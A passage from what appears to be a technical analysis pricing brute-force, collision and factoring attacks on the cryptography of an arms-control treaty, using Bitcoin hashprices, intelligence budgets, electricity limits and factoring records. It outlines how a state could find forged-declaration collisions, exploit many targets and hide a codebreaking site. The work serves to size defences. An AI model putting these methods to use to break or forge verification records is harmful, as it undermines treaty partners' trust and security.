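The hashrate also changes with the profitability of mining. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put it at about 940 exahashes a second for the third quarter of 2026, when low revenue had forced older machines to shut down. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty fell from a record 156 trillion in October 2025 to 125 trillion in June 2026. That fall amounts to only about a third of a bit.

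At the November rate the network performs 2^80 hashes in 19 minutes. At the third-quarter rate it needed 21.

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives specifications for two mining machines. The S21 XP performs 270 trillion hashes a second and draws 3,645 watts, which is 13.5 joules per trillion hashes. The older S19K Pro needs 23 joules for the same number. On the S21 XP, 2^80 hashes would take 1.6 × 10^13 joules, or 4.5 gigawatt-hours.

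Miners quote the price of hashing as the hashprice, the revenue that one petahash a second (10^15 hashes a second) earns in a day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) calculates it by dividing the value of a day's new coins and fees by the network's hashrate. The hashprice is a reasonable estimate of the rent for hashing capacity, because a miner has little reason to refuse a customer who pays more than mining Bitcoin would. Belov put it at $19.04 on 6 December 2026, down from $25.93 a week earlier. One petahash a second is 8.64 × 10^19 hashes a day, so 2^80 hashes would take 13,992 days at that rate and cost $266,000 at the 6 December price. At $32, close to the price in mid-2026, they would have cost about $450,000.

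The electricity bill gives an independent check on the hashprice figure. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 4.5 gigawatt-hours cost $227,000, or 85 percent of that figure. The remainder gives the owner of an S21 XP 77 cents a day towards the price of the machine. A state that bought its own machines would have to pay their full price. If each cost $3,000 and lasted four years, the total for 2^80 hashes would rise to about $333,000, which is only a third of a bit above the hashprice figure. A modern machine costs more to run than to buy, unlike Wiener's.

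### The cost of 80, 112 and 128 bits

The table gives the cost of 2^80, 2^112 and 2^128 Bitcoin hashes, using the November hashrate, the efficiency of the S21 XP and a hashprice of $19.04.

| Security level | Time for the whole Bitcoin network | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 19 minutes | 4.5 GWh | $266,000 |
| 112 bits | 158,000 years | 19 million TWh | $1.1 quadrillion |
| 128 bits | 10 billion years | 1.3 trillion TWh | $75 quintillion |

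Eighty bits is inadequate against a state. A site with 10,000 machines of the newer type could perform 2^80 hashes in about five days, using 36 megawatts. Diffie pointed out in 1998 that borrowing thousands of other people's computers works for winning contests, but codebreakers need hardware they can hide. A site of this size would be easy to hide, because its machines would make up only about a quarter of one percent of the Bitcoin network. If a government diverted them from mining for a week, nobody could tell from the blocks the network produced.

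At the prices in the table, computing 2^112 hashes would cost roughly ten times the world's annual economic output and use more than 600 years of the world's electricity generation. Computing 2^128 would take about as much energy as the sun radiates in 12 seconds. The security levels at which a state's budget might determine whether it can complete the search lie mostly between 80 and 112 bits. The network would take two weeks to compute 2^90 hashes, at a cost of $273 million, and 39 years to compute 2^100, at a cost of $279 billion.

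### What a mining chip cannot do

A state could not attack a treaty's cryptography by renting Bitcoin miners. Their chips hash a block header in Bitcoin's format and report only the rare results that meet a target, so they cannot search for two declarations with the same hash or test guesses at a sealed declaration. They also cannot attack other hash functions, such as SHA3-256, or elliptic curves. The table shows what efficient hashing costs once someone has designed a suitable chip.

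The table slightly overstates the cost of attacking SHA-256 itself. Each Bitcoin hash applies SHA-256 twice, so a chip that needed only one application could do the same number of trials for about half the energy, which lowers every cost in the table by one bit. Declarations that fill several blocks of input need not cost more to attack, because the attacker can process the unchanging beginning once and vary only the end.

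Design costs raise the price of the first attack. EFF spent $80,000 on design and Wiener allowed $500,000 for development, but a chip made with current technology would cost far more to develop. Suppose that design, manufacturing masks and testing came to $100 million. The first 80-bit attack would then cost around $100 million instead of $266,000, and the next attack on the same hash function would cost $266,000. At 90 bits the design would add about a third to the bill, and at 100 bits its cost would be negligible. A treaty that relied on an unusual hash function would make the opponent pay for a new chip, which is a real obstacle at 80 bits but no help at the levels a treaty ought to use.

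### Finding a collision without a giant memory

The obvious way for the declaring state to find a collision in a 160-bit hash is to store about 2^80 results of 20 bytes each and look for a match. That would take an impossible amount of storage, 24 trillion terabytes.

Paul van Oorschot and Wiener worked out in the 1990s how to avoid almost all of this storage. Each processor hashes a random value, turns the result into a new input, hashes that, and so on, producing a trail of values. It stops when it reaches a value with an easily recognised feature, such as 32 zeros at the front, and sends only the trail's starting point and endpoint to a central store. If two trails reach the same value, they are identical from then on and stop at the same endpoint. When the store receives the same endpoint twice, a processor retraces both trails to find the step at which they merged. The two different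 inputs just before that step have the same hash.

With 32 zeros as the stopping rule, trails average about four billion steps. A search of 2^80 steps would produce 2^48 endpoints, which at 40 bytes per trail would take up about 11 petabytes, or a few hundred large disks. If the site with 10,000 machines had chips for this job that ran as fast as mining chips, each machine would send about 2.5 megabytes a second, which ordinary network equipment can handle. A stricter stopping rule would save storage, but the processors would take longer to finish their trails after a collision had already happened.

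A cheating state needs a collision between an honest-looking declaration and a false one, meaning that both have the same hash. To find one, it can prepare many versions of each, differing only in spacing or in a random field, and use each hash value to select the next version to hash. Half the values select an honest-looking version and half select a false one, so about half of the collisions pair an honest-looking version with a false one. For an n-bit hash, this raises the expected work from about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) steps for any collision to 1.77 × 2^(n/2) for a useful one.

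That is less than one bit above the simple estimate. Storage and communication add to the cost, as Galbraith argues in general terms, but with this method they add little for a 160-bit hash, so a designer should not count on the attacker running out of memory.

### Many targets for one search

The table gives the cost of searching for one secret, but an attacker with many targets can often test them together. Diffie mentions a 1987 proposal by Yvo Desmedt for a machine to break a million DES keys. If the same known message is encrypted under a million different keys, the attacker can encrypt it under each trial key and compare the result with all million ciphertexts. The first match comes about a million times sooner, which reduces the attacker's work by about 20 bits.

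A treaty archive could give the inspecting state the same opportunity. Perry and Zhukov's estimate puts 30 years of warhead records at about 110 million. Suppose that each record had a field with the same entry, such as "in storage", sealed with its own 128-bit random number. The inspecting state could hash this entry with one guessed number after another and compare each result with the whole archive. It would expect its first match after about 2^101 hashes, at a cost of about $680 billion. That is a lot to pay to learn that one warhead is in storage, but it is far less than the $75 quintillion in the table.

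The comparisons would add to this cost. Looking up a value in a large memory can use much more energy than computing a hash on a modern chip, although a filter on the chip can reject most values before the lookup. Including a unique record number in every hash is a more reliable remedy, because each guess then tests only one commitment and the search again requires the full 128 bits of work.

Finding many collisions takes less work per collision than finding one. A hundred times the work needed for one collision produces ten thousand times as many pairs, and so about ten thousand collisions. A declaring state gains from this if it can use any collision it finds, for instance between two versions of a standard opening passage that many declarations share. Inspectors can force the state to begin a new search for each declaration by supplying a fresh number to go at the start.

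An attacker may be able to do part of the search before the target key exists. If a state will use its long-term key to process a predictable input, such as the number of the first record, its opponent can run through all the possible keys in advance and store a condensed table of the results. With a k-bit key, the opponent can later recover the real key in about 2^(2k/3) steps, using a table with about as many entries. For an 80-bit key that is about 2^53 steps, which the 10,000-machine site would finish in a fraction of a second. A deadline doesn't protect against this kind of preparation. The two states can make any earlier table useless by including a random value that they choose when the treaty begins. With 128-bit keys, the preparation itself is infeasible.

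### How far prices can fall

The costs in the table apply to December 2026, but a treaty may have to keep secrets for a generation. In the 1970s, some of the experts the National Bureau of Standards consulted expected the cost of a DES machine to fall tenfold every five years, which is a halving every year and a half. The machines already described allow a rough check. If they had run for three years, each key tested would have cost about 17,000 times as much as a Bitcoin hash does now on Wiener's machine, and 70,000 times as much on EFF's. These ratios are approximate because the operations are different and the current hashprice is unusually low. They correspond to a fall of 14 bits in 33 years or 16 bits in 28, so the price halved about every two years, more slowly than those experts expected.

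If hashing costs kept falling at the observed rates for another 30 years, security would drop by about 12.6 to 17 bits. The cost of 2^112 hashes would fall from $1.1 quadrillion to between $9 billion and $180 billion, within reach of a major state programme. 2^128 hashes would still cost at least $570 trillion.

A physical limit may stop the fall before then. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The S21 XP uses 2^32 times as much energy for a single hash.

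This limit alone does not make a 128-bit search impossible, though writers on cryptography sometimes argue that it does. If a machine could test a key by erasing one bit, 2^128 tests would take about 270 terawatt-hours, or roughly one percent of the electricity the world generates in a year. By the same arithmetic, 2^112 tests would take about as much energy as 2^80 hashes do today.

No known machine comes close to testing a key so cheaply. A Bitcoin hash takes roughly a quarter of a million elementary logic operations, and conventional circuits discard information at nearly every one. If each operation erased one bit using the minimum possible energy, a hash would use 7 × 10^−16 joules, less than today by a factor of about 2^14. Computing 2^112 hashes would then take around 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $50 billion at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The $9 billion projection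 is therefore too low for conventional chips, although $180 billion remains possible. Computing 2^128 hashes would take more than 2,000 years of the world's electricity generation at the present rate.

Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that can compete with a mining chip. Leaving those aside, a 128-bit level should resist brute force for as long as any treaty is likely to last, if the attacker cannot spread the work over many targets. A 112-bit level is safe from brute force at present prices, but present prices are a poor basis for deciding how to protect a warhead inventory that must stay secret until the 2050s.

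## Estimating what a state can spend

At December 2026 prices 2^80 hashes cost $266,000, and each further bit doubles the bill. The same arithmetic run backwards turns a budget into bits:

bits within reach = 80 + log2(budget / $266,000).

Spending ten times as much raises the security level a state can break by only 3.3 bits. Outsiders rarely know what a government spends on codebreaking, but if their estimate is off by a factor of four, that level changes by only two bits.

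### The key-length report of 1996

Seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie and Wiener, produced an influential estimate of this kind in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze et al., 1996). They sorted attackers by budget, priced the hardware each could afford and recommended a key length to protect against each. The last column of the table adds what the same budget, not adjusted for inflation, would buy today.

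| Attacker | Budget | Key length recommended in 1996 | Bitcoin hashes for the same sum in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | 50 bits | 2^71 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 55 bits | 2^75 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 60 bits | 2^80 |
| Big company | $10 million | 70 bits | 2^85 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 bits | 2^90 |

Blaze and colleagues assumed the agency would use $10 chips that each tested 200 million DES keys a second. A $300 million machine built from these chips would find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds on average. They thought an agency could afford it because the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the United States built to salvage one Russian submarine, had cost more.

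A 75-bit key was still within this agency's reach. The paper that recommended this length estimated that the machine would find one every 70 days, at $19 million each, and remarked that the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". In a three-year working life, the machine would test about 2^78 keys. That standard suits commerce, where few secrets are worth $19 million to a spy. A treaty does involve secrets worth that much, such as a single key that protects all of a state's warhead records, so it needs a level at which the opponent's whole budget is unlikely to be enough to break even one key.

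Blaze and colleagues recommended 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits to the required key length over that time.

The 1996 report's 90-bit recommendation has held up, partly because the report overstated what an attacker could do. EFF's 1998 machine cost about 15 times as much as the report's machines for the same speed, even counting only materials, which is a difference of about four bits of key length. Clayton finds that the report's speeds for reprogrammable chips are also too high, by enough to change the key length by a couple of bits. The meeting behind the report was supported by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to export stronger encryption than US policy allowed, so it had no reason to object to low estimates of what an attack would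 cost.

Prices also fell more slowly than the report assumed. If the computation a dollar buys had doubled every 18 months, the agency's $300 million would have gone from buying 2^78 operations to nearly 2^99 by now. It actually buys about 2^90, though some of the gap arises because a Bitcoin hash is a bigger computation than a DES trial. So it took 31 years for a 90-bit search to come within the 1996 agency's budget.

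### From intelligence budgets to an agency programme

The guess of $300 million was about one percent of annual US intelligence spending, which totaled $28 billion in 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) reports that a congressional committee accidentally published data on the budget that year. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later leaked the classified budget for 2013, which gave the NSA $10.8 billion. This was about a fifth of the money for national intelligence that year, before spending cuts, according to yearly totals that the Federation also keeps.

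The US government now publishes two intelligence budget totals a year, one national and one military, with almost no breakdown of either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence disclosed a national request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027 in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the military request as $50.0 billion, which brings the total to $131.9 billion. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that Congress appropriated $106.3 billion for 2024.

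Congress may grant less than the agencies ask for. For 2026 they asked for $33.6 billion for military intelligence, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports that they received $30.9 billion. For national intelligence in 2025 they asked for $73.4 billion, and ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) reports an appropriation of $73.3 billion. If the NSA still gets a fifth of the national programme, it has roughly $17 billion a year.

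A $10 billion codebreaking programme, called the "agency programme" from here on, would fit easily into these budgets. Over ten years, it would take about six percent of the NSA's estimated budget and less than one percent of all US intelligence spending. Nobody could confirm or rule out such a programme from the published totals. The military request for 2027 is $19 billion above the previous year's appropriation, and the Department of War keeps the details classified.

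At $266,000 for 2^80 hashes, $10 billion buys 2^95.2 hashes. At the mid-2026 price, it bought 2^94.4. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) implies a price of about $38.60 per petahash per day for rented hashing on 9 October, twice the December price. By December, a customer could therefore buy twice as many hashes for the same money, a gain of one bit. The price fell because mining became less profitable, not because chips improved.

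An agency could not realistically rent on this scale, because $10 billion would hire the whole Bitcoin network for more than 16 months. If it bought its own machines, the budget would pay for nearly the same number of hashes, 2^94.9 at the machine and electricity prices assumed earlier. The agency would run about a million machines drawing 3.9 gigawatts for four years, and would spend two thirds of the money on electricity.

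The same million machines would compute 2^87 hashes in a week. This figure applies to a declaring state that has a week to find a collision after it receives the inspectors' random number.

### A national effort, and the electricity it would need

The largest sum worth considering is about $1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the American armed forces for one year, and describes the defence budget as 3.22 percent of national output. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend about half that sum, $500 billion, on American data centres over four years. A "national effort" of $1 trillion would buy 2^101.8 hashes at the December price, or 2^101.1 at the mid-2026 price.

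Electricity may limit a state before money does. An S21 XP computes 2^87.8 hashes per terawatt-hour. China generates more electricity than any other country, about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, which would be enough for 2^101 hashes if all of it went to hashing. The United States, with about 4,400 terawatt-hours, would reach 2^100. China's figure is the "physical ceiling" used below.

| Opponent | Resources | Bitcoin hashes | Chance of finding a 112-bit key | Chance of finding a 128-bit key |
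|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency programme | $10 billion | 2^95 | 1 in 131,000 | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| National effort | $1 trillion | 2^102 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67 million |
| Physical ceiling | 10,000 TWh, a year of China's electricity | 2^101 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 134 million |

The chances hold if testing a key costs as much as computing a Bitcoin hash, which takes two SHA-256 evaluations. They would double if a test took only one.

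The ceiling is lower than the reach of the national effort. A state using its own machines could pay for about 14,000 terawatt-hours with $1 trillion. That is more than China generates in a year, so no state could spend the money in one year. Spread over ten years, the national effort would draw about 155 gigawatts continuously. Each year it would use nearly three times as much electricity as all the world's data centres consumed in 2025, which the International Energy Agency puts at about 485 terawatt-hours.

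The ceiling is for one year with current chips, but a treaty can last much longer. China's entire electricity supply for thirty years would give 2^106 hashes. A more realistic tenth of the supply for ten years would give 2^101, the same as the entire supply for one year. The ceiling is much lower for smaller states. North Korea, the declaring state in the escrow proposal, generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, enough for 2^92 hashes. A reviewer could use that lower figure only if confident that no larger state would help North Korea.

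### AI data centres as codebreaking hardware

A government that took over its country's AI data centres to get computing power quickly would gain little for attacking hash functions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts and performs roughly 15 trillion simple integer operations a second. One SHA-256 evaluation takes somewhat more than a thousand of these operations, so the chip can do around 10 billion evaluations a second. An S21 XP Bitcoin miner does 540 trillion, counting both evaluations in each Bitcoin hash. For the same energy, it does about 10,000 times as many evaluations as the H100, so a state using H100s could break about 13 fewer bits of security.

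Ten million H100s running for a year would perform about 2^81 hash evaluations. A site with 10,000 purpose-built hashing machines would perform as many in a week. Most of the extra speed of newer AI chips comes from low-precision matrix arithmetic, which doesn't speed up hashing.

AI chips have the advantage of being reprogrammable. If a treaty changed its hash function, an AI data centre could start attacking the new one the same day, while a hashing site would need new chips. AI chips are also more competitive on some other attacks, including those on public-key systems. And they can run AI models that look for better attacks, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in finding the weaknesses disclosed in 2026. A better attack could be worth far more than 13 bits, but it can't be predicted from a state's budget.

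Existing data centre sites may matter more to a state than the chips in them. Philpot reports that listed cryptocurrency mining companies have announced over $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and describes them keeping their land and grid connections while replacing the machines. A state could do the reverse by installing code-breaking machines in an AI data centre, and a site that already has several gigawatts of power and cooling would save it years of construction.

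### Hiding the programme

An agency programme needs a chip factory, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. A state without one would have to order from abroad, where a foreign intelligence service might notice. But it could settle for older technology. Bitmain's S9, a 2016 mining machine with 16-nanometre chips, used about 98 joules per trillion hashes, seven times as much as the S21 XP, so a state restricted to chips of that age would lose only a little under three bits. The state could also disguise a large order for hashing chips as a mining company's, since the two look much alike. China would have little need for this cover because Bitmain is a Chinese firm.

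The power supply is harder to disguise. A load of 3.9 gigawatts takes the output of about four large nuclear reactors, and the substations and cooling equipment show up on satellite photographs. A site like that would have been very unusual ten years ago, but companies now build AI data centres on a similar scale. An inspector who saw one from above would still have to find out what the machines inside were doing.

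Illegal mining gives some idea of how much computing can go on without permission. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, yet Philpot puts the country's share of the network at about 115 exahashes a second in the third quarter of 2026. Mining at that rate takes between 1.6 and 2.6 gigawatts, depending on the machines. In ten years the machines would compute 2^95 hashes, the same number as the agency programme.

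This evidence has limits. The Chinese miners are hiding from their own authorities, who have caught many of them, and small scattered sites are easier to overlook than one large one. But miners have to connect to the Bitcoin network to get paid, which gives analysts something to measure, while a codebreaking site would not need to send anything out. Even when a state does mine, the figures can be hard for outsiders to interpret. Venezuela's hashrate rose by a fifth in one quarter during a nationwide mining ban. Analysts attribute most of the country's mining to the state, but Philpot says it's unclear whether new machines arrived or the state found more power for the old ones.

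A hidden programme also needs a reliable grid. The output of Iran's state-linked miners fell from about 9 exahashes a second to 2 after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy infrastructure in February 2026. A search can stop and resume without losing its work, so interruptions only delay it, but a state at war might not be able to wait.

None of these methods would hide the national effort. Its 155 gigawatts would be about 11 times what the Bitcoin network would draw if every miner used an S21 XP. The other side would probably see the construction years before the search finished. It could then insist on longer hashes and new setup parameters for later declarations, but not for sealed declarations it had already handed over.

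### Which opponent to plan for

Schneier, who co-wrote the 1996 report, doubts that agencies spend their money on enormous searches. In the budget that Snowden leaked, the director of national intelligence said the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier (2013) responded in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* that the mathematics would still be the most secure part of any encryption system. He worried more about software bugs, bad passwords and companies that hand over keys. The forgeries in real proof systems, which took almost no computing, support this view.

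The price of cheating by other means also limits what a rational state would pay. Spending $1 trillion to hide 50 warheads comes to $20 billion per warhead. Even the agency programme would cost $200 million per warhead, and a state could probably keep them at an undeclared site for less. The search would also divert money and gigawatts of power from building AI, which the same government may regard as a more urgent contest. A larger budget is easier to justify if one search yields every record in a rival's arsenal, or if the target is a standard that others use too. Blaze and colleagues similarly argued in 1996 that a $300 million machine was hard to justify for a single target but reasonable against a cipher used around the world.

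A treaty partner is better placed than most organisations to estimate its opponent's budget, because it knows who the opponent is and can see the size of its economy and its power stations. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul avoid making such an estimate because they argue that an organisation can seldom identify its attackers, let alone measure their power. They instead assume that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolate from there. A commercial baseline from 1982 is also an odd starting point when the opponent is a government.

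The best reason to plan for the national effort anyway is that the extra protection adds little overhead. The national effort reaches only seven bits further than the agency programme. Seven more bits of security against collisions require 14 more bits of hash output, which is less than two bytes per hash. Secret keys and random numbers grow by even less. Blaze and colleagues noted in 1996 that strong encryption took hardly more computing than weak encryption, and advised using the strongest level everywhere. Succinct proofs are an exception, because a higher security level can make them noticeably larger or slower to produce.

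Sealed inventories, long-term keys and setup secrets should therefore withstand the national effort, with a margin for attackers who may keep working for decades. A collision that the declaring state must find within a week is a smaller threat. In a week, the agency programme could compute 2^87 hashes, and the national effort could compute between 2^92 and 2^93 with all 155 gigawatts running.

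## Pricing attacks on public-key cryptography

A $10 billion agency programme could compute 2^95 hashes and a $1 trillion national effort 2^102. Several of the most valuable targets in a treaty system, however, belong to public-key cryptography, where a key's length is a poor guide to its security level. These targets include digital signatures, the secrets behind a Groth16 setup and the Pedersen generators.

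Against a good cipher, an attacker can do nothing better than try keys, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. But a formula links a public key to its private key, so an attacker can try to calculate the private key instead of guessing it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who factors it learns the private key. Other systems rely on discrete logarithms. In the older kind, the attacker knows a prime p, a number g and the remainder when g^x is divided by p, and has to find x. On an elliptic curve, the attacker knows a point P and its multiple xP, and has to find x.

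The length a key needs depends on the best attack on the mathematical problem behind it. *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* (Bernstein, 2025) lists two discrete-logarithm computations from 2020. One solved a 30,750-bit problem in a binary field (a number system built from strings of bits), while the other, modulo an ordinary prime, reached only 795 bits.

### Factoring with the number field sieve

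The fastest known way to factor a large RSA number on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. It looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of N, the number to factor. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3), which gives the factors 7 and 13. Guessing such a pair is infeasible when N has hundreds of digits, so the sieve builds one from many small pieces.

The attacker first chooses two polynomials that share a root modulo N. A good choice keeps the numbers in the next stage small. That stage is sieving, in which computers put an enormous number of pairs of whole numbers into both polynomials and keep each pair for which both results factor entirely into small primes. Thousands of machines can do this independently. The third stage, linear algebra, is one very large calculation that finds a set of pairs in which every small prime occurs an even number of times, so that their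 product is a square on both sides. This stage is much harder to distribute because the machines have to exchange data constantly. The final stage takes the square roots and computes the factors, and is short by comparison.

The number of operations grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

For a 2,048-bit number, ln N is about 1,420 and ln ln N is about 7.26, so (ln N)^(1/3) is about 11.24 and (ln ln N)^(2/3) is about 3.75. The exponent is then 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.75, or about 81, and e^81 is about 2^117, which corresponds to 117 bits. Barker and Barker's estimate of 112 bits and Lenstra and colleagues' estimate of 106 are lower because the formula omits a correction that nobody can calculate exactly. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing two key lengths than for estimating the work needed to break one.

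The work needed to break RSA grows sub-exponentially with key length. The formula gives 87 bits for a 1,024-bit RSA key and 117 bits for a 2,048-bit key, whereas doubling the length of a cipher key doubles its security level. RSA keys therefore have to be much longer than cipher keys to reach the same level.

### The factoring records

In February 2020 Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges. The job took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Sieving took about nine tenths of that computing time.

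The previous factoring record lasted six and a half years. Eric Lu broke it on 3 September 2026 by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), a database entry for one of the number's prime factors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit RSA-896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Lu used Devin, a coding agent from the software company Cognition, and Weis used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs.

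The formula supports Weis. The table scales up the measured cost of RSA-250 and assumes a price of one cent per core-hour.

| Length of N | Result of the formula | Core-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 2^79 | 2,700 (measured) | $240,000 |
| 896 bits | 2^82 | 18,000 | $1.6 million |
| 1,024 bits | 2^87 | 540,000 | $47 million |
| 2,048 bits | 2^117 | 630 trillion | $55 quadrillion |

At these prices, the agency programme could factor a number of about 1,250 bits, and the national effort one of about 1,460. But these prices are for general-purpose processors, and a state would do better with custom hardware. In 2003, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer designed a custom machine on paper, TWIRL, and estimated that a $10 million version could finish the sieving for a 1,024-bit number within a year. Nobody has announced building one. If modern custom hardware cut the cost a hundredfold, the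 national effort could factor a number of about 1,700 bits. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would still cost about 500 times the national effort's budget, assuming no better method than the published sieve.

An attacker with a hundred times more hardware can break keys only 240 bits longer, and the designer can easily add those bits. A better attack algorithm is a bigger worry than more hardware.

### One computation, many connections

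The number field sieve also computes discrete logarithms modulo a prime. The linear algebra yields the logarithms of many small primes, and a short final stage, the descent, expresses the target in terms of them. Everything before the descent depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and reuse the results against everyone who uses that prime.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) introduced the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Many internet servers agreed on encryption keys by the Diffie-Hellman method, which relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and millions of them shared a handful of standard primes. After a week of precomputation for one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute.

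"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" (2015) estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years of precomputation, and then 30 core-days for each connection. It suggested that special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could process one such prime a year. Breaking one prime would have let a passive eavesdropper decrypt connections to 18 percent of the million most popular HTTPS sites, and breaking a second would have exposed traffic to 66 percent of the virtual private networks surveyed. The paper argued that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having already broken such a prime.

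The figure of 45 million core-years now looks too high. Boudot and colleagues set the 795-bit record in Bernstein's list, using about 3,100 core-years for the discrete logarithm, and needed about 900 to factor a number of the same length. Scaling the discrete logarithm figure by the formula gives about 1.7 million core-years for a 1,024-bit prime, or $150 million at a cent per core-hour. The linear algebra would be the awkward part, since a state would need a single very large, tightly connected machine.

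At that price, a widely used prime is an obvious target, and a treaty system that adopts it is exposed to the same attack. If the system uses its own prime, an attacker has to spend the full amount to break that system alone, but the other state then has to check that nobody deliberately chose a weak prime.

### Elliptic curves and Pollard's rho

The sieve works because ordinary numbers break up into small primes, but points on an elliptic curve have no obvious equivalent. Bernstein quotes Victor Miller, who proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1986, as arguing that this type of attack "is not likely to work on elliptic curves". Over the following decades, researchers found weak classes of curves but published no general shortcut.

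That leaves Pollard's rho, a form of collision search. The attacker starts from a random combination aP + bQ, where Q = xP is the public key, and uses a fixed rule to step from each point to another combination. The attacker always knows the current values of a and b. If two trails reach the same point by different combinations, then

aP + bQ = a′P + b′Q, and so x = (a − a′)/(b′ − b),

with the division done modulo n, the number of points in the group. The attacker can spread the trails over many machines and compare only their endpoints, as in van Oorschot and Wiener's search for hash collisions.

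Finding x takes about 0.89 × √n point additions if the attacker treats each point and its mirror image as one. The security level in bits is therefore almost exactly half the bit length of n, or about 80 bits for a 160-bit curve, 128 for a 256-bit curve and 192 for a 384-bit curve. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* uses the same benchmark and calls a curve weak if finding discrete logarithms on it takes noticeably fewer than √n operations.

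The best-documented computations solved problems far smaller than those in use. In 2009 a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, solved a 112-bit prime curve in about six months on more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, using roughly 2^56 steps. In 2016 Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues used reprogrammable chips to solve a problem of about 117 bits on a curve over a binary field. By this method, a 256-bit curve would take 2^72 times as much work as the PlayStation computation.

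Attacking a 160-bit curve would cost about $240 million at the December 2026 price of hashing, if each point addition takes as much computation as 2^10 hashes, the top of the range that Lenstra and colleagues allow. The agency programme could pay for 40 such attacks.

As with hash collisions, each additional key on the same curve costs less to break than the first, but Pollard's rho cannot feasibly break even the first key on a 256-bit curve.

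### Curves that support pairings

Groth16, the proof system in Perry and Zhukov's warhead passport, needs a curve with a pairing, which gives the attacker a second method of attack. An attacker who knows P and xP can pair each with another point H to get e(P, H) and e(xP, H). The second result equals the first raised to the power x. Both results are elements of a finite field, a number system in which the sieve works, so the attacker can solve for x there instead of on the curve.

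*Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* traces this technique to the mid-1990s, when researchers used it against a vulnerable class of curves. On an ordinary curve such as P-256, the corresponding field is so large that nobody could write down one of its elements. Pairing-friendly curves need a field small enough to compute in, so their designers have to balance the difficulty of the two attacks.

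BN254, for years the usual curve for short proofs, has coordinates modulo a 254-bit prime p. The curve gives about 127 bits of security against Pollard's rho. The pairing's results lie in a field with p^12 elements, whose size is 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits. NIST equates a 3,072-bit RSA modulus with 128 bits of security, so the curve and the field seemed about equally hard to attack.

Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu upset this balance in 2016 with the extended tower number field sieve. The field's degree, 12, is composite, so one can build the field in two steps, for instance an extension of degree 3 followed by one of degree 4. Kim and Barbulescu arranged the sieve in the same two steps, which let them use polynomials designed for a field of smaller degree. The numbers that must factor into small primes became much smaller as a result.

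BN254 has an additional weakness because its prime comes from a short polynomial, p = 36u⁴ + 36u³ + 24u² + 6u + 1 for a chosen number u. For primes with such a special form, the new method lowers the constant in the sieve formula from 1.923 to 1.526, which reduces the estimated work in a 3,048-bit field from 2^138 to 2^110. Judging by NIST's figure for RSA, the formula overestimates the work at this size by about 11 bits, so BN254's security drops to about 99 bits. Barbulescu and Sylvain Duquesne did a much more careful analysis and arrived at about 100.

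In response, Sean Bowe designed BLS12-381 for Zcash in 2017 with a 381-bit prime, which makes the field 4,572 bits. The coordinates are longer, but as Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the group still has a 255-bit order, so Pollard's rho takes about 2^127 steps. For an attack on the field, the formula with the lower constant gives 2^130, or about 119 bits after the same correction. The security firm NCC Group estimated 117 to 120 bits in a review for Zcash, and Aurore Guillevic later estimated about 126 bits.

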